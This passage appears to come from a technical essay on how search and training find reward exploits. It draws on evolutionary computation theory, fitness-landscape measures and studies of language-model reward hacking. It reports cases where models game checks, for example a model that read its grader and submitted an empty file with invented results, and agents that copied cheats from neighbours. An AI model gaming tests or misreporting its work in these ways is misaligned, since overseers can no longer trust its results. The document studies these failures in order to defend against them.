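This works only if the population contains parents with different zeros, but selection tends to fill a population with near-copies. *Achieving Tight O(4ᵏ) Runtime Bounds on Jumpₖ* (Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, 2024) proves that a variant of a standard genetic algorithm still reaches almost perfect diversity on this function. Its expected running time is at most of the order of μn·log k + 4ᵏ/p, where μ is the population size and p is the probability of using crossover in a round. The proof requires μ to be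 at least of the order of kn and p at most of the order of 1/k. With 100 bits, a jump size of 5, a population of 500 and crossover in a fifth of rounds, the two terms add up to about 86,000. Such bounds leave out constant factors, but the gap between this figure and 26 billion is too large for those to matter much.

The compact genetic algorithm stores only the probability of a one at each position between rounds. In each round, it samples two strings and shifts the probabilities towards the better string. It can therefore produce the best string without first reaching the edge of the valley. In *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA*, Benjamin Doerr (2019) gives its running time with good settings as of order n·log n + 2ᴼ⁽ᵏ⁾, and proves that the running time is at least exponential in k for every setting.

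*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Carola Doerr, 2018) defines black-box complexity as the fewest evaluations any method would need if it didn't know which function from a given class it faced and could learn about the function only by scoring candidates. For Jump functions on n bits, except those with the very widest valleys, this number is of the order of n/log n, which is fewer evaluations than there are bits. Methods that achieve such figures often exploit the known structure of the problem, so they aren't typical, but they show that a wide valley doesn't protect a score on its own. The margin of safety shrinks when the search method has information about where exploits tend to be.

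### When a language model proposes the changes

A language model can have a lot of this information because its training data covers many programs and many ways of cheating. It can also write a whole program in one step. A line of code that deletes a file may differ from the line it replaces by more than a hundred bits, so random bit flips are very unlikely to produce it. If the language model proposes an exploit with probability p, the expected wait is 1/p proposals, however many bits the exploit changes. If p is one in 1,000, a run of 3,000 proposals has a 95 per cent chance of including an exploit. Searches such as AlphaEvolve's make thousands of calls to language models in a full run, so an exploit that rare would probably turn up.

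The value of p depends on the model, the prompt and the starting program, and it can be higher or lower than for random mutation. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied this without selection. They had a language model make 300 successive changes to a small program that controlled an agent on a grid. They accepted every valid result, so that only the model's own tendencies could steer the sequence. They counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which keep a program's control structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

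They ran 150 such chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons in 300 steps. Many chains ended up alternating between the same few programs. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, produced about 143 skeletons.

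| Source of the changes | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Classical operator, average | 270 | 143 |
| Gemini, asked for "exploratory modifications", average | 269 | 140 |
| Gemini, asked for "a small mutation", average | 52 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, lowest | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, highest | 301 | 225 |

As the table shows, changing a few words in the prompt could raise structural change from almost none to as much as the classical operator produced. Gurkan and colleagues found it hard to predict which wordings would do this, because prompts with similar meanings often gave very different results. The comparison between models is weaker evidence, because it used only four prompts per model and no repeats. The programming language was also tiny, and selection might overcome a model's usual tendencies.

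These results suggest that how soon search finds an exploit depends on which structures the model tends to write. The model may repeatedly propose an exploit with a familiar structure, while one with a structure it never writes may not appear during the whole run. Changing the model or prompt can reverse which of the two is easier to find, so the designer should estimate p for the combination that will be used, by sampling proposals and counting the exploits. Even if none of 1,000 proposals is an exploit, p could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and the expected wait as short as about 330 proposals.

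### Rare answers under policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of p is the probability that the starting model gives an exploit as its answer. Shang and colleagues prove a bound on the damage that rare exploits can do in their softmax model with a single prompt. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward differ only on some set of answers, whose total starting probability is p₀. The bound compares a model trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward. Up to time T, the probabilities that the two models give to any group of answers differ by at most ε, provided that

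p₀ ≤ 2ε / (Δ·exp(10·B²·T)).

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B is the length of the longest feature vector (1 in the simplest case). Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so Δ is at most 2. If the designer tolerates a difference of one percentage point, p₀ can be at most about 5 in 10 million for one unit of training time, 2 in 100 billion for two units, and 1 in 10¹⁵ for three. Each further unit divides this limit by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

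Each unit is a short amount of training. If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, with rewards of 1 and −1, it takes 3.3 units to raise the probability of the better one to 90 per cent. The theorem's guarantee would cover that much training only if p₀ were below about 4 in 10¹⁷, which is too small to check by sampling. The theorem therefore supports the general claim that very rare errors have little effect for a while, but it can't be used to certify a real training run.

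The bound is this strict because it has to cover the worst case. If each answer's logit moves independently, the softmax formula gives a much longer wait. Once the model has settled on its other answers, an exploit with probability p that scores A above average gains probability at a rate of about p²·A, so it takes roughly 1/(p·A) units of time to become common. For a one-in-a-million exploit that scores 1 above average, that is about a million units. But if the exploit shares features with answers that training is already reinforcing, its probability can grow exponentially, and the wait may then depend only on the logarithm of 1/p.

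Real training also works from samples, so it can't directly reward an answer that the model never gives. If the exploit's probability stays at one in a million, a run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10 per cent chance of including it, and a run that samples 10 million should include it about ten times. As in the evolutionary case, the first encounter takes 1/p samples on average.

### Training that brings exploits within reach

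All these estimates treat p as fixed, but a model that becomes more capable, or that learns to cheat in one place, may become more likely to find exploits elsewhere. Pan and colleagues (2022) trained agents of different sizes on faulty rewards, and in some environments the true reward fell suddenly once agents passed a certain level of capability. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a motorway, while larger ones held cars back on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway could go faster. We would expect a sudden change like this when a search crosses a valley, but a gradual rise in ability could also produce it.

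*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that share an architecture and the first stage of training. V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. Both worked on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, which they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one run, R1-Zero read the program that would check its work, found that the program required a trained model but never opened the file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

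V3 used an exploit in 0.6 per cent of runs (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). If these rates applied to every attempt, the average wait for an exploit would be about 170 attempts for V3 and about seven for R1-Zero. The intervals are consistent with roughly two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, each in 275 scored runs, so the overall gap is clear. The breakdown by type of task is less reliable. It gives V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, but there were only about 70 runs of each type, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4 per cent.

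Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes a closer comparison, of one model before and after reinforcement learning. Its researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples, then used reinforcement learning in an environment that the model could cheat. On a separate set of programming problems, the model's rate of reward hacking rose from 3 per cent before reinforcement learning to 17 per cent after it. The cheats differed in form from those in training, so the model had learned something more general than one trick.

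Capability alone doesn't explain the exploit rates. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of Thaman's standard tasks, the most of the 13 models, and used no exploits on them. Its exploit rate rose to 1.2 per cent on harder versions, which took about twice as many steps to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts. V3's rate rose from 0.6 to 3.9 per cent and R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. The increases for the Claude models are too small to be significant individually, but the rate rose for all 13 models. An estimate of p from easy tasks is therefore likely to be too low for difficult ones.

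A designer can also lower p by changing the environment. When Thaman restricted access to files and protected the checking programs, among other measures, the average exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no loss of successful runs.

### After the first discovery

In an evolutionary search, an exploit can spread through the population in much less time than the search took to find it. Suppose one candidate in a population of 1,000 is an exploit with the highest score. Binary tournament selection fills each place in the next generation by drawing two candidates at random and copying the better one. A place goes to another candidate only if neither draw is the exploit. So if the other candidates make up a share Q of the population, they make up Q² of the next generation, and Q raised to the power 2ᵗ after t generations.

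| Generation | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exploits | 0.1% | 3% | 23% | 64% | 98% | 99.97% |

Takeover time is the number of generations until all but one of the N candidates are copies of the best. It is about log₂N + log₂(ln N), which is 13 generations for a population of 1,000 and 24 for a million. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derive this formula for a form of selection by rank and report that binary tournaments perform identically in expectation. Larger tournaments are faster. If each place in the next generation goes to the best of ten candidates, takeover in a population of 1,000 needs about four generations.

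The calculation ignores mutation and chance. A single copy of an exploit can be lost through bad luck in the draws, and it dies out about a fifth of the time unless the algorithm always keeps its best candidate. In a tournament, an exploit that scores a thousandth of a point more than everything else spreads as fast as one that scores double. The size of the lead does matter when candidates reproduce in proportion to their scores. An exploit that scores twice as much as the rest then takes 20 generations to take over a population of 1,000, and one that scores 1 per cent more takes about 1,400.

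Language-model agents that work together can spread an exploit without any selection. Vaid gave networks of 256 agents a programming problem with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always wrote honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats among the other 191 rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Over the whole experiment, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

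Some of this rise came from agents discovering the cheat independently. The first cheats came from about 21 of the 191 agents (11 per cent), but only six agents were next to the planted cheater, so most of these cheats must have had another cause. Failure seems to have been one cause, because in a separate experiment 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

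The spread that did occur came from imitation, which can copy a cheat even after it is rejected. Tournament selection reproduces candidates only because of their scores, so a rejected cheat leaves no descendants. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record cheated too. Imitation also depends on which model sees the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The models' weights never changed, and all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the networks moved on to a second problem.

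Removing exploits from the pool of parents would therefore stop selection from copying them, but a team of agents could still learn from a cheat left in its shared record. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

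## Measuring a landscape before training, and the limits of such tests

Theorists could calculate the waiting times for Jump and trap functions because they had built those landscapes and knew where each valley was. A designer with a real reward usually doesn't have this knowledge and can only score candidates. Since about 1990, researchers have looked for statistics, computed from a sample of scored candidates, that would indicate how hard a landscape is to search.

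### Fitness-distance correlation

The best-known of these statistics is the fitness-distance correlation, which Jones and Forrest proposed in 1995. It is the ordinary correlation between the scores of a set of candidates and their distances from the global optimum. On bit strings, the distance is usually the number of positions in which two strings differ. For m candidates with scores fᵢ and distances dᵢ, the correlation is

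r = (1/m)·Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / (s_F·s_D),

where f̄ and d̄ are the averages and s_F and s_D the standard deviations. If the score rises steadily towards the optimum, r is −1. Jones and Forrest call a problem straightforward if r is −0.15 or lower, misleading if it is 0.15 or higher, and difficult if it lies in between. Jones set these thresholds by experiment, as *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) points out, and recommended looking at a plot of score against distance when r is close to zero.

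On the four-bit trap, the average score over all 16 strings is 1.3125 and the average distance from 1111 is 2.

| Number of ones | Strings | Score minus average | Distance minus average | Product, times number of strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6875 | 2 | 3.375 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.6875 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.3125 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.3125 | −1 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.6875 | −2 | −5.375 |

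The last column adds up to 6, and dividing by 16 gives 0.375. Dividing that by the standard deviations, 1.102 for the score and 1 for the distance, gives an r of 0.34, so the trap counts as misleading. Without 1111, r would be exactly 1.

The correlation r indicates whether fitness guides a search towards the optimum or away from it, but not how long the search will take. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality The ND Family of Fitness Landscapes* (Beaudoin, Verel and colleagues, 2009) cites Jones's proof that joining copies of a problem end to end leaves r unchanged. Ten joined traps therefore have the same correlation as one trap, 0.34, although the (1+1) EA takes far longer to escape from one of the ten than from a trap on its own.

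Jones and Forrest found that the measure, r, predicted a genetic algorithm's performance in many cases. It was consistent with the surprising results on the Tanese and Royal Road functions, and it indicated when one way of encoding numbers as bits worked better than another. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) reports that r approaches zero on NK landscapes once each bit's contribution depends on more than three others.

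### Where the correlation fails

Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, built a score that a genetic algorithm can optimise even though r, the correlation between score and distance to the optimum, is practically zero. The score falls with the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string, so 00001111 scores higher than 01010101. Altenberg made the string of all ones the single best. Flipping every bit of a string keeps the number of switches the same but turns a string close to the optimum into one far from it, so the two strings' contributions to the correlation cancel. Altenberg also adjusted the score so that a plot of score against distance shows no pattern.

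The genetic algorithm used crossover at a single point and no mutation. Altenberg ran it 200 times at each length.

| Bits | Runs that found the best string | Average evaluations in those runs | Compared with all possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 56,300 | 1 in 300 |
| 32 | 93% | 164,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 50 | 41% | about 1 million | 1 in a billion |

With mutation and no crossover, the algorithm settled on strings that were half zeros and half ones and never found the best one. The same score was fairly easy to optimise with one set of moves and practically impossible with another, even though r was the same for both. When Altenberg instead measured distance by the number of crossovers needed to reach the optimum, the correlation was clearly negative, as it should be for an easy problem. A designer who uses the measure should therefore count distance in the moves the search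 will make.

Altenberg left open whether a strongly positive or strongly negative correlation could also be wrong. A year later Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith (1998), in *Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions*, described functions that are highly misleading by this measure but that both a genetic algorithm and a simple hill climber optimised easily. Jansen (1999), in *On Classifications of Fitness Functions*, gives a version for n bits. A string of ones followed by zeros, such as 1100, scores n + 1 plus its number of ones. Every other string scores n minus its number of ones.

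Nearly all strings are of the second kind, so scores generally rise with distance from the best string, which is all ones. Jansen describes the correlation as very small, but for 20 bits this formula gives 0.999, which fits Quick and colleagues' description. A hill climber first goes the wrong way, removing ones until it meets the ridge, at the latest at the string of all zeros. It then climbs from 1000… to 1100… and so on to the top. For 20 bits, the two stages together take at most about 40 steps.

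A plot of score against distance doesn't show whether the points of a ridge form a path, because it shows only how many strings have a given score at a given distance. Moving each point of the ridge to an unrelated string with the same number of ones would destroy the path but leave the plot unchanged. Quick and colleagues note that most functions that share a ridge function's plot are hard to optimise.

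The four-bit trap can also produce the opposite error. If 1111 scored 16 instead of 4, r would be −0.30, which counts as straightforward. But the order of the scores would be the same, so a hill climber would still usually end at 0000. Rank correlation is a better test for a search that uses only the order of the scores. Here it is 0.62 whatever 1111 scores, as long as that score is the highest.

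Ties in score between neighbours can also make r less useful to the designer. Beaudoin and colleagues made 16-bit landscapes from an easy and a deceptive trap function and varied how many of a string's neighbours had the same score as the string itself. More ties brought r closer to zero in both kinds of landscape. Once the average string had more than seven such neighbours, a genetic algorithm succeeded in about 70 per cent of runs on either kind, which could not have been predicted from r.

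### Measures that don't need the best solution

Calculating the fitness-distance correlation requires knowing the global optimum, so it is mainly useful on test problems. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) describes a toolbox, pyXla, that instead measures distances from the best candidate in the data. This can reverse the result if the data doesn't include the optimum. For example, if a sample from the four-bit trap contains every string except the optimum, 1111, the best candidate in it is 0000. The correlation between score and distance from 0000 is then −1, so the trap looks as easy as a problem can be.

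The toolbox's developers also applied it to the training of a small neural network. They found an almost perfect correlation along the training run and concluded that training was not getting stuck in local minima. But a run that gets stuck can also produce a perfect correlation. The hill climber that goes from 0011 to 0001 to 0000, for example, scores 1, 2 and 3 at distances 2, 1 and 0 from its own best string.

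Autocorrelation can be calculated without knowing the optimum. The researcher takes a random walk through the landscape, moving to a random neighbour whatever its score, and correlates the score at each step with the score one or more steps later. *Novel Metric based on Walsh Coefficients for measuring problem difficulty* (2022) uses this correlation to define ruggedness. High values mean that neighbours have similar scores, so the landscape is smooth, and values near zero mean that a candidate's score is a poor predictor of its neighbours' scores.

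A smooth landscape can still lead a search away from the best solution. If the score is the number of ones in a 20-bit string, the scores at successive steps of a random walk have an autocorrelation of 0.90, and the (1+1) EA finds the best string in under 200 rounds on average. A trap that covers all 20 bits also has an autocorrelation of 0.90, because it differs from a steady slope at only one of about a million strings. Starting from all zeros, the same algorithm needs about 10²⁶ rounds to find the best string.

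Low autocorrelation doesn't always mean that search will do badly, either. Altenberg mentions an earlier counterexample for the related correlation between parents' and offspring's scores. Good parents' offspring were no better on average than bad parents' offspring, but they varied more, so the chance of an improvement stayed high and evolution was rapid. In *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance*, Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues recount Rothlauf's argument that an encoding in which small changes have large effects makes any search more random. This randomness makes easy problems harder but misleading problems easier.

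A local optima network keeps more of the landscape's structure than a single number can. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) defines each node as a local optimum, and its basin of attraction as the set of starting points from which hill climbing ends there. It weights a link from one node to another by the probability that a random step from a point in the first basin lands in the second. *Local Optima Networks* (2014) also defines escape links, which join two optima if changing the first in at most D places and then climbing can lead to the second.

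The four-bit trap's network has two nodes, 0000 with a basin of 11 strings and 1111 with a basin of five. With D set to 2, a link runs from 1111 to 0000 but none runs in the other direction, because every string within two flips of 0000 leads back to it. The network shows the trap clearly only because someone has already found both optima. The example landscape in *Local Optima Networks* has 18 bits, or 262,144 strings, which a computer can list in full. Ten joined four-bit traps have 1,024 local optima, and a researcher can only sample a space of programs or essays. A sampled network tends to leave out optima that are hard to find, including rare exploits.

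### Why no general test exists

In *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization*, He, Reeves, Witt and Yao (2007) asked whether any statistic could reliably measure problem difficulty. They define a difficulty measure as one that assigns each function a value for how hard it is for a given search algorithm. They distinguish the measure from its realisations, the procedures that compute it exactly or approximately. A predictive realisation gives its answer before anyone runs the search.

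They proved that predictive realisations that run in polynomial time do not exist in general, unless certain standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result covers approximate realisations as well as exact ones.

A simple example shows how such a result can arise. Take a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, and score strings of 2n bits by their number of ones, except that a string scores 2n + 1 if its first half is a setting of the variables that makes the formula true and its second half is all zeros. If no setting makes the formula true, the exception never applies and the (1+1) EA soon reaches the best string, all ones. If some setting does, the algorithm will almost certainly still climb to all ones first, and to improve further it must then flip at least n bits at once.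 A fast test that could tell the easy score from the hard one would also decide whether the formula can be true, and computer scientists usually assume that no fast method can do that for every formula.

The test in this example is allowed to read the scoring rule. A test that can only score candidates is more limited, whatever one assumes about complexity. If one string in a 40-bit landscape is an exception, a million random samples have about a one in a million chance of including it. If they miss it, the samples look exactly as they would if there were no exception.

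The proof rules out only a fast test that works for every function, which leaves open slow tests, tests that are right about most functions met in practice, and reliable tests for a restricted class. If each bit contributes separately to the score, for example, the problem is always easy. Jansen discusses a less trivial class, NK landscapes in which each bit interacts only with the k bits next to it. An exact method solves these in polynomial time if k is small. If each bit can instead interact with any k others, the problem is already intractable in general at k = 2. But Jansen cites experiments in which landscapes from the easier class with k = 1 varied extremely in difficulty for a genetic algorithm. Jansen therefore argues that anyone who proposes a measure must state the class of functions for which it works.

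### Two functions instead of one

All these measures, like the tests for deception, describe only the score, which is a further obstacle when assessing reward gaming. On the four-bit trap, a correlation of 0.34 is a bad sign for a designer who wants 1111, but a mildly good one for a designer who wants 0000 and regards 1111 as an exploit.

Someone worried about gaming would rather know how the proxy relates to the goal's best solution, but for most real tasks nobody knows the best solution. One possible substitute, though not an established test, is to correlate the proxy score with distance from solutions already known to be good. The designer would collect solutions that experts have approved, sample candidates from the search or the starting model, and measure each candidate's distance from the nearest approved solution. A positive correlation would mean that the proxy tends to give higher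 scores to candidates farther from the approved solutions, which would be a reason to revise it before training.

A negative correlation would be much weaker evidence that the proxy is safe. For the designer who wants 0000, the correlation between the trap score and the distance from 0000 is −0.34, but it is −1 if the sample leaves out 1111. So the test gives its most favourable result when the exploit is missing from the data. It would therefore be worth having people inspect candidates that score highly but are far from every approved solution. Some will be exploits, but others may be discoveries like AlphaGo's shoulder hit, which was also far from what experts would have played.

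Choosing a distance measure would also be difficult. Counting changed words would put two equally good essays far apart, and Altenberg's results suggest that the distance should reflect how the search moves. In the simplest softmax model of policy gradient, all answers are equally far from one another, so the distances would not vary and no correlation could be calculated. The test therefore seems better suited to evolutionary searches over programs or designs, where each candidate has a parent and one can count the steps between candidates.

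### Landscapes of programs written by language models

*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps searches in which a language model writes new programs from old ones. Each run kept a population of 20 programs and evaluated up to 2,000. The six tasks were packing items into bins as they arrive, three kinds of route planning, driving a simulated car up a hill, and finding a formula for bacterial growth. The researchers used six language models from the generation of GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, all far behind today's models.

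Programs have no natural distance between them, so the researchers built a graph of programs and linked two as neighbours if the model had produced one from the other. They found rugged landscapes with many local optima of similar quality, especially in the packing and routing tasks. They also found no funnel, the overall slope towards one best region that many routing and scheduling problems have.

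Scores were distributed very differently across tasks. In the packing and routing tasks, about 80 per cent of the programs scored in the best fifth of the range. In the formula task, 98 per cent were far from the best score, because a small change to a formula often changes its predictions completely. In the car task, most programs did badly, a few did very well and hardly any fell in between, so the score gave the search little guidance.

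The graphs had few links. On one routing task, the average program had between 2.2 and 4.8 neighbours, depending on the language model, which the researchers took as a sign of a fragmented landscape. But the low count is partly a result of the method. The graph contains only the steps the search took, so if each new program had exactly one parent, the average would be about 2 on any landscape. The graph also exists only after a search has run, so it is more useful for planning the next run than for vetting the first. The study looked only at the score, so it provides no evidence about how many high-scoring programs were exploits.

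### Ranking accuracy and the harm of an error

For language models trained on human preferences, ranking accuracy is a standard test of how well the proxy matches the goal. Each prompt in the test has one answer that people prefer and one or more that they reject. Ranking accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the preferred answer above all the rejected ones. The test counts every wrong ranking equally, but in Shang and colleagues' theory some errors are harmless or even helpful, which implies that they should not all count the same.

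They therefore proposed a harm-aware version. It ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the average reward of the language model about to be trained. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2 and a rejected one 0.3. If the model's own answers to the prompt average 0.5, training will tend to make the rejected answer less likely, so the error doesn't count. If they average 0.1, training may reinforce the rejected answer, so the error counts. In the theory, the average reward never falls during training, so an answer that starts below it stays below it. A variant also gives more weight to answers that the model is likely to produce.

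The harm-aware test has to be repeated for each language model, because the average depends on the model's own answers. The extra work is small compared with training.

Shang and colleagues checked whether these tests are predictive by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per pairing. They used another reward model, kept out of training, as a substitute for human judgment. They measured how well each version of ranking accuracy predicted which of the 13 would lead to the largest improvement.

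The harm-aware version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement. Weighting by probability did not consistently help. But the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 for every version of the test, and in some settings it was negative. With only 13 reward models to compare, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so none of these values is clear evidence on its own. The harm-aware version's advantage over ordinary accuracy is more credible, because it recurred with different prompts, a different stand-in for human judgment and a GPT model as judge.

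Shang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the correlations stayed weak. A ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, and benchmarks often lack the kinds of prompts and answers that come up in training. In their experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, predicted the result much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. A developer choosing between reward models would therefore do better to test them on the training prompts than to rely on a published benchmark ranking.

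## Choosing a search method

Whether a search reaches an exploit depends on how it moves through the landscape, and a designer can usually choose the search method. Researchers in evolutionary computation have built several methods for escaping deceptive scores, in order to find good solutions that ordinary selection misses.

### Novelty search

Novelty search deals with a misleading score by ignoring it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used novelty search to evolve neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze.

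The designer first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's position when its time ran out. The algorithm then calculates each new robot's novelty, which is the average distance from its final position to those of its nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots. The most novel robots reproduce, and any robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enters the archive. Once many robots have stopped in the same corner, another robot that stops there has low novelty, so selection favours robots that end up somewhere new. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal, but only to determine when to end the search.

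One comparison used the same evolutionary algorithm with an ordinary score that increased the closer a robot finished to the goal. This score correctly ranks a robot at the goal highest, but both mazes have dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, a robot must go through low-scoring areas to get round them. A third version of the algorithm chose parents at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Ordinary score | Random selection |
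|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | no figure |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while search guided by the ordinary score needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, choosing parents by score worked no better than choosing them at random.

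The last row shows a case where novelty search fails. With two outer walls removed, a robot could leave the maze and keep scoring as novel by stopping at new places outside, without learning anything about the maze itself.

How behaviour is described also matters. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its ordinary score, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in very different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the search treated a promising new route as an old dead end. Precision mattered less, since the search still reached the goal with the maze divided into just 16 squares, though it took about three times as long.

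Gravina and colleagues later found that novelty search and their own method, surprise search, had the same advantage over an ordinary score in other mazes. Surprise search rewards behaviour that differs from a prediction based on recent generations.

Quality-diversity methods reintroduce the score, but only to compare candidates that behave similarly, so that the search finds a varied collection of good solutions. In MAP-Elites, for example, a mediocre candidate of an unusual kind can survive as the best in its category and lead to something better. But a faulty score still determines which candidate survives in each category, as it did in Rainbow Teaming.

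### Searching for rare scores

Frequency fitness assignment counts how often the algorithm has met each score and prefers the candidate whose score it has met less often, regardless of whether that score is high or low. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* adds this rule to the (1+1) EA and to two more advanced algorithms.

Suppose the modified (1+1) EA starts at 0000 on the four-bit trap, which scores 3, and produces the child 0001, which scores 2. The algorithm has now counted each score once, and it accepts ties, so it moves to 0001. If the next child is 0011, which scores 1, the algorithm has counted that score once and the score of 2 twice, so it moves again. It can continue this way through 0111 to 1111, although every step except the last lowers the score.

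The rule uses scores only as labels, so changing the scores makes no difference as long as different scores stay different. OneMax, which counts the ones in a string, gives strings with zero to four ones the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The trap gives them 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4. With the same random choices, the algorithm therefore visits the same strings on both functions. The same argument applies to traps of any length and to Jump functions in which each number of ones has its own score, so the valleys in these functions don't make them harder than OneMax for this algorithm.

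In experiments, the method's average running time on traps seemed to grow only polynomially with the string length n, whereas the ordinary (1+1) EA needs about nⁿ rounds. However, the method slows algorithms down on problems they already solve well, and it did not help the (1+1) EA on plateaus. It also needs a score with fairly few possible values, because if almost every candidate had a different score, every score would be equally rare and the counts would give no guidance.

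Hutter and Legg (2006), in *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, had already proposed a related method, which picks a random score from the population's range and copies a candidate with that score. They argued that the whole population need not converge on the maximum score, because a user needs only one candidate that has it.

### Hidden exploits

These methods will also find the maximum-scoring candidate when it is an exploit. Suppose the designer of a 20-bit trap wants the string of all zeros, and the string of all ones scores highest but is worthless. The ordinary (1+1) EA would practically never get from all zeros to all ones. With frequency fitness assignment, the exploit is as easy to find as the best string of OneMax. The algorithm also visits the intended string, but it returns the exploit because that has the highest score it has met.

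This use of the result is an inference, but it follows directly from the relabelling argument. Heavy-tailed mutation has the same drawback to a lesser degree.

Novelty search would also reward robots for exploiting a bug that let them pass through walls in the maze simulator, because they would reach places no other robot had. A score based on progress towards the goal would reward using the bug only when it brought a robot closer. Because novelty search favours such exploits, it could be useful for testing a reward before training. A designer could run it in a sandbox, score everything it finds with the proposed reward and inspect the candidates that score surprisingly well.

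Bäuerle and colleagues report that reward hacking was a frequent failure in their experiments with AlphaEvolve, a powerful evolutionary search, and remained common even after the critique agent had checked the set-up. They did not run a weaker search on the same problems, so their study doesn't show how much the strength of the search contributed to the reward hacking.

Too little exploration can also lead to gaming if the exploit is easier to reach than the intended behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that settled on locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered the safe one. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did the same, as did agents trained with different settings for entropy regularisation, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied. Adding randomness to each choice is therefore not always enough to reach a safe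 strategy. Even a search that found the safe strategy would keep it only if it earned a higher reward than the exploit.

### Blurring the landscape

Evolution strategies explore by changing a model's parameters at random. In Qiu and colleagues' version, each iteration makes 30 copies of the model, adds Gaussian noise to every parameter and scores the copies. It then updates the parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α·(1/N)·ΣZᵢεᵢ,

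where N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's score relative to the average, in standard deviations, and α sets the size of the step. The model therefore moves towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt.

On average, this update climbs the mean score of randomly perturbed models instead of the score of the model itself. The effect is to blur the landscape. If a single parameter has a Gaussian peak of height h and width w, noise with spread s reduces the height to

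h·w / √(w² + s²).

If s is 0.5, an exploit of height 10 and width 0.01 shrinks to a height of 0.2, because almost every perturbed copy misses it. An intended peak of height 1 and width 1 keeps a height of 0.89, so the search now ranks it above the exploit. But an exploit of height 10 and width 1 keeps a height of 8.9, and any exploit of height 10 still beats the intended peak if it is wider than about 0.045.

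Blurring also spreads a narrow exploit over a wider area. The exploit of width 0.01 becomes about 0.5 wide, which creates a faint slope towards it for a search that starts 0.5 away. If the intended solution is the narrow peak, blurring hides the solution instead.

Small differences in width matter more in a model with many parameters, because the loss of height multiplies across independent directions. Suppose an exploit is ten times as high as the intended peak and half as wide. In one direction, the exploit is still much higher after averaging over the same noise, at 7.1 to 0.89. If the two peaks have these widths in ten directions, the intended peak is slightly higher, at 0.33 to 0.31. Evolution strategies may therefore be able to avoid exploits that are only moderately narrow, provided that the exploits depend on many parameters at once.

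### The conciseness experiment

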